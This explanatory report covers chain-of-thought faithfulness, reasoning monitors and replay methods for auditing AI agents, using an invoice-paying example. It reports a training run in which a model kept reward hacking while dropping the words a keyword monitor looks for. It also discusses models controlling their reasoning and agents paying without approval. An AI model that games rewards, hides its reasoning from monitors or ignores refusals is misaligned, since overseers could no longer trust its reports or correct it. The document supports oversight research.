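In one common test, researchers add a hint at the answer to a question and check whether a model that uses the hint says so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time in experiments that Yanda Chen and colleagues published in 2025, though these models are still more faithful than non-reasoning models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness also varies with where and how a cue reaches the model.

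Another kind of test changes a model's written reasoning and checks whether its action changes too. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small models that managed log files, some of them locked. It used pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. The models' actions tended to follow the supplied reasoning, even when that reasoning contradicted the history. In harder cases, the lock changed once before the decision. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the currently locked file in 17 pairs and the currently unlocked one in 4, as if it had missed the change. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37.

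These findings are compatible because reasoning text can cause an action and still leave out another cause. The invoice agent might write that Alder Print is a known supplier and pay partly for that reason, without mentioning that an email calling the invoice urgent also influenced the decision.

According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, how much the text matters also depends on how hard the task is. If a model needs to write down intermediate steps to complete a task, a monitor can read them. A model probably doesn't need such steps to decide whether to pay an invoice, so the text may have little to do with the decision.

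### A training run that taught a model to keep quiet

Training can make the text less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were "reward hacks", ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

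| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features in the middle row are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. By that measure, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80, a drop of about 10% rather than 61%. The model still discussed most of its hacks, but used far fewer of the words that a keyword search would look for. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement while hacking became more common.

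In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the use of such words stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although this was one small run and the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

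Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep reasoning text useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make this text less useful: solving problems without writing reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects reasoning text to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The trend isn't uniform, though, as Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, can control its reasoning better than any current model.

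### The case for reading it anyway

Even at the end of Google's training run, the reasoning included mentions of 63.6% of the hacks. A monitor that recognised every mention would have caught those hacks, including some that might have left no sign in the list of tool calls.

*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that a monitor model that read a coding agent's reasoning could detect reward hacking far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. This worked even when the monitor was weaker than the agent, as when GPT-4o monitored o3-mini. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

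If the invoice agent writes "I'll skip the approval to save time" in its reasoning, the company has a good reason to hold the payment. But it should still check for an approval when the reasoning contains nothing suspicious. It should also be wary of using the reasoning as an explanation in an audit, because the stated reason may not be the real one. Testing this requires running the agent again under changed conditions.

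### Three kinds of replay

Engineers use the word "replay" for at least three different things.

In playback, a program reads the recorded model outputs and tool replies in their original order, without calling the model or any tool. This always produces the same trace, so playback is well suited to testing a new rule on old runs. It can't show what the agent would have done if an event had been different. If an engineer changes event 6 from "approved" to "refused", the payment still follows at event 7, because the program reads the next recorded output. The engineer could mistake this for evidence that the agent ignores refusals.

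Resampling means giving the model the recorded context again and letting it generate a new output. The agent may then act differently, even if the context is unchanged.

In exact reproduction, the program also calls the model again, but the model has to produce the same tokens as before. An auditor could use this to check whether a recorded output came from the model the company names.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

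At temperature zero, the sampling program always chooses the most probable token, but Rabanser and colleagues found that outcomes still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the main cause to how servers group requests.

Computers round the results of their additions, so the order of adding can matter. With three significant digits,

(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230 + 4 = 1230

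1230 + (4 + 4) = 1230 + 8 = 1240

The operations that language models use to generate text normally add numbers in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the common explanation that results vary because a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. When its researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, they got the same result every time.

However, the fixed order depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a sum of four numbers. If the batch has one request, the processor splits the sum between two cores to keep both busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four requests, each core can work on whole requests and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The rounding in one customer's request can therefore depend on how many other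 customers are using the server.

The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used operations that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

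*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors can also change outputs, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. An agent's runs can diverge further because one changed word in a search can bring back different emails.

### The price of identical outputs

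Operations that work the same way at every batch size can't use the fastest method for each size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally and 55 seconds deterministically. Improving one component cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds. Zhao and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on a bigger model, from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds for one generation step. Their system keeps most of the fast operations and pads every batch to the same size during generation, cutting the time to 32.6 milliseconds.

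Making one request deterministic can slow down the others in its batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the throughput of a batch of 11 requests fell by 56% when only one of them had to be deterministic. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency, using specially written operations and a fixed set of software. These figures come from different models, hardware and baselines, so they indicate a range of possible performance losses but can't be used to rank the systems.

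A "deterministic" setting may also fail to make a replay exact. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used server programs. During the original run, the model generates its output one token at a time, but a server that resumes from a saved point reads the whole history in larger pieces. One test compared the model's raw scores for the next token under these two conditions. For Gemma3-4B, the four configurations gave identical scores in only 3 to 192 of 384 comparisons. For Llama3.1-8B, three configurations matched every time and one matched only 3 times.

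The chosen token is often the same even when the scores differ, so these tests don't measure how often a replay would take a different action. Qin and colleagues also built a server program, Vosti, whose scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It has a machine-checked proof that, under stated assumptions about the underlying software, batching and reusing stored results don't change the scores.

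### What the company has to store

The amount of information depends on the kind of replay:

| Kind of replay | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Playback | Every model output and tool reply, in order |
| Resampling | The full context at the saved point, the sampling settings, a copy of the tools' state, and access to the same model |
| Exact reproduction | All of the above, plus the model's weights, the random seed, the same hardware and software, the same division of the model among processors, and deterministic inference |

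A replay produces the same tokens, even at a temperature above zero, if the server stores the random seed and ties it to the request, as Zhao and colleagues' system does.

Souza and colleagues' provenance system records enough to play back the model's side of a run. Its data model can also represent the versions of models and tools, but the implementation doesn't record them. Reproducing a run exactly requires still more information, which a company that uses a model through a provider usually can't obtain because it controls neither the weights nor the servers.

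Resampling is more informative than exact reproduction for studying alternatives, because exact reproduction would produce the same payment every time. Tiny rounding differences hardly change the token probabilities, so they hardly affect the estimates from resampling.

### Would the agent have paid after a refusal?

In the invoice run, the manager approved the payment at event 6. The auditor's question is about a counterfactual, a case that didn't happen: would the agent have paid if the manager had refused? For an agent that acts at random, the useful answer is a probability:

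q = Pr(the agent pays invoice 118 | events 1–5, then "refused")

An engineer can estimate q as follows:

1. Restore the inbox, the payment records and the agent's memory to their state after event 5, in a test environment without real money.
2. Give the agent its original context, with "refused" in place of "approved".
3. Let it continue until it stops, and note whether it pays the invoice.
4. Reset everything and repeat.

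Suppose the agent pays in none of 50 repetitions. By the same calculation as for clean runs, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The true probability could therefore still be as high as about 6%, which is a lot for an agent that handles thousands of invoices. If the agent paid once, the estimate would be 2% and the upper limit about 9%. That payment would also prove that the agent can ignore a refusal.

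The engineer should repeat the experiment with "approved" left in place. If the agent pays in all 50 of those runs and in none after a refusal, the manager's answer affects whether the agent pays. But if it pays in 48 of 50 runs after a refusal, the original run complied with the rule only because the manager happened to agree.

Keeping the original run's random numbers and changing only the manager's answer can make the result depend on an arbitrary detail of the software, even though it may seem more faithful to that run. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of paying after a refusal, and the program draws a number between 0 and 1 to decide. One program might pay if the number is below 0.3, and another if it is above 0.7. Both give the agent the same 30% chance, so the company has no reason to care which one it uses, but with a recorded number of 0.2, only the first pays.

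### Using resampling to test reasons

The same method can distinguish the three agents described above. The engineer restarts each one after event 4, before it asks for approval, and changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Agent E | Agent F | Agent G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | asks | asks about half the time | asks |
| Remove the approval rule from the instructions | asks less often | no instruction to remove | asks |
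| Remove "for approval" from the invoice | asks | asks about half the time | asks less often |

This is better evidence than the agent's own explanation because it measures what changes the behaviour. But it doesn't show whether the agent had good grounds for what it did, and it tests only the causes that somebody thinks to vary. Removing the approval rule would show that the rule isn't why agent G asks, but the real reason, the wording of the invoice, would stay hidden if nobody suspected it.

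### What resampling assumes

A replay requires restoring the environment to its earlier state. If the bank's records now include the payment from the original run, the agent may decline to pay simply because the invoice looks settled. A database is easy to copy, but nobody can restore a supplier's website or a manager's mood to how it was at the time. The engineer has to simulate those parts, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

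The model also has to be unchanged. A provider may update a model without changing its name, and the new version could behave differently at the saved point. As a partial check, the engineer can resample with nothing changed and see how often the original action recurs. If an action the agent took in March never recurs in 50 attempts, either it was rare to begin with or something has changed, and the engineer can't tell which from this check alone.

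The context must also be complete. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the restored agent starts without text that may have shaped its original decision. If a manager who normally gives a reason replies only "refused", the agent could suspect a test.

Finally, all 50 repetitions start from the same invoice and the same five events. The engineer can learn a good deal about this situation from them but very little about other suppliers, even by running more.

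### Finding the step that decided a failed run

When a run has gone wrong, resampling can also help to find where. Let pᵢ be the probability that the run fails, given its first i events. The engineer estimates pᵢ from several saved points and looks for the largest jump. Suppose the agent has paid a fraudster, and 50 continuations from each point give these results:

| Restart after the agent has… | Continuations that pay the fraudster |
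|---|---|
| read the forged email | 10% |
| looked up past payments | 8% |
| written a note that Alder Print has changed banks | 88% |
| asked for approval | 90% |

The note was the decisive step, because the agent would probably have avoided the fraud before it but rarely did afterwards. The differences of two percentage points elsewhere are too small to be meaningful, since with 50 continuations from each step, chance can produce differences of 10 percentage points or more.

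This method takes a lot of computation, since a run with 100 steps would need 5,000 continuations. Alternatively, a person or a language model can read the trace and name the responsible step. Wang and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 on locating the responsible step, component or agent in long runs, including the benchmarks TRAIL and MAST.

In a run of 20 steps, random guessing finds the labelled step 5% of the time, so even a modest accuracy score can beat chance. But the label may be debatable. One annotator could blame the step where the agent believed the forged email, and another could blame the payment, which was the last chance to stop. If the label follows one annotator, a method that picks the other's step counts as wrong, although its answer may be just as useful for fixing the agent.

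An engineer can also ask a model to suggest which step caused the failure, then resample from just before and just after that step. This takes 100 continuations instead of 5,000 and tests the suggestion directly. If the failure rate barely changes between the two points, the engineer can try the next candidate.

Some failures have no single decisive step. If two forged emails contain the same account number, removing either one may not change the result, because the other is enough to mislead the agent. An engineer who removed only one email at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the failure, so the test also has to include removing both.
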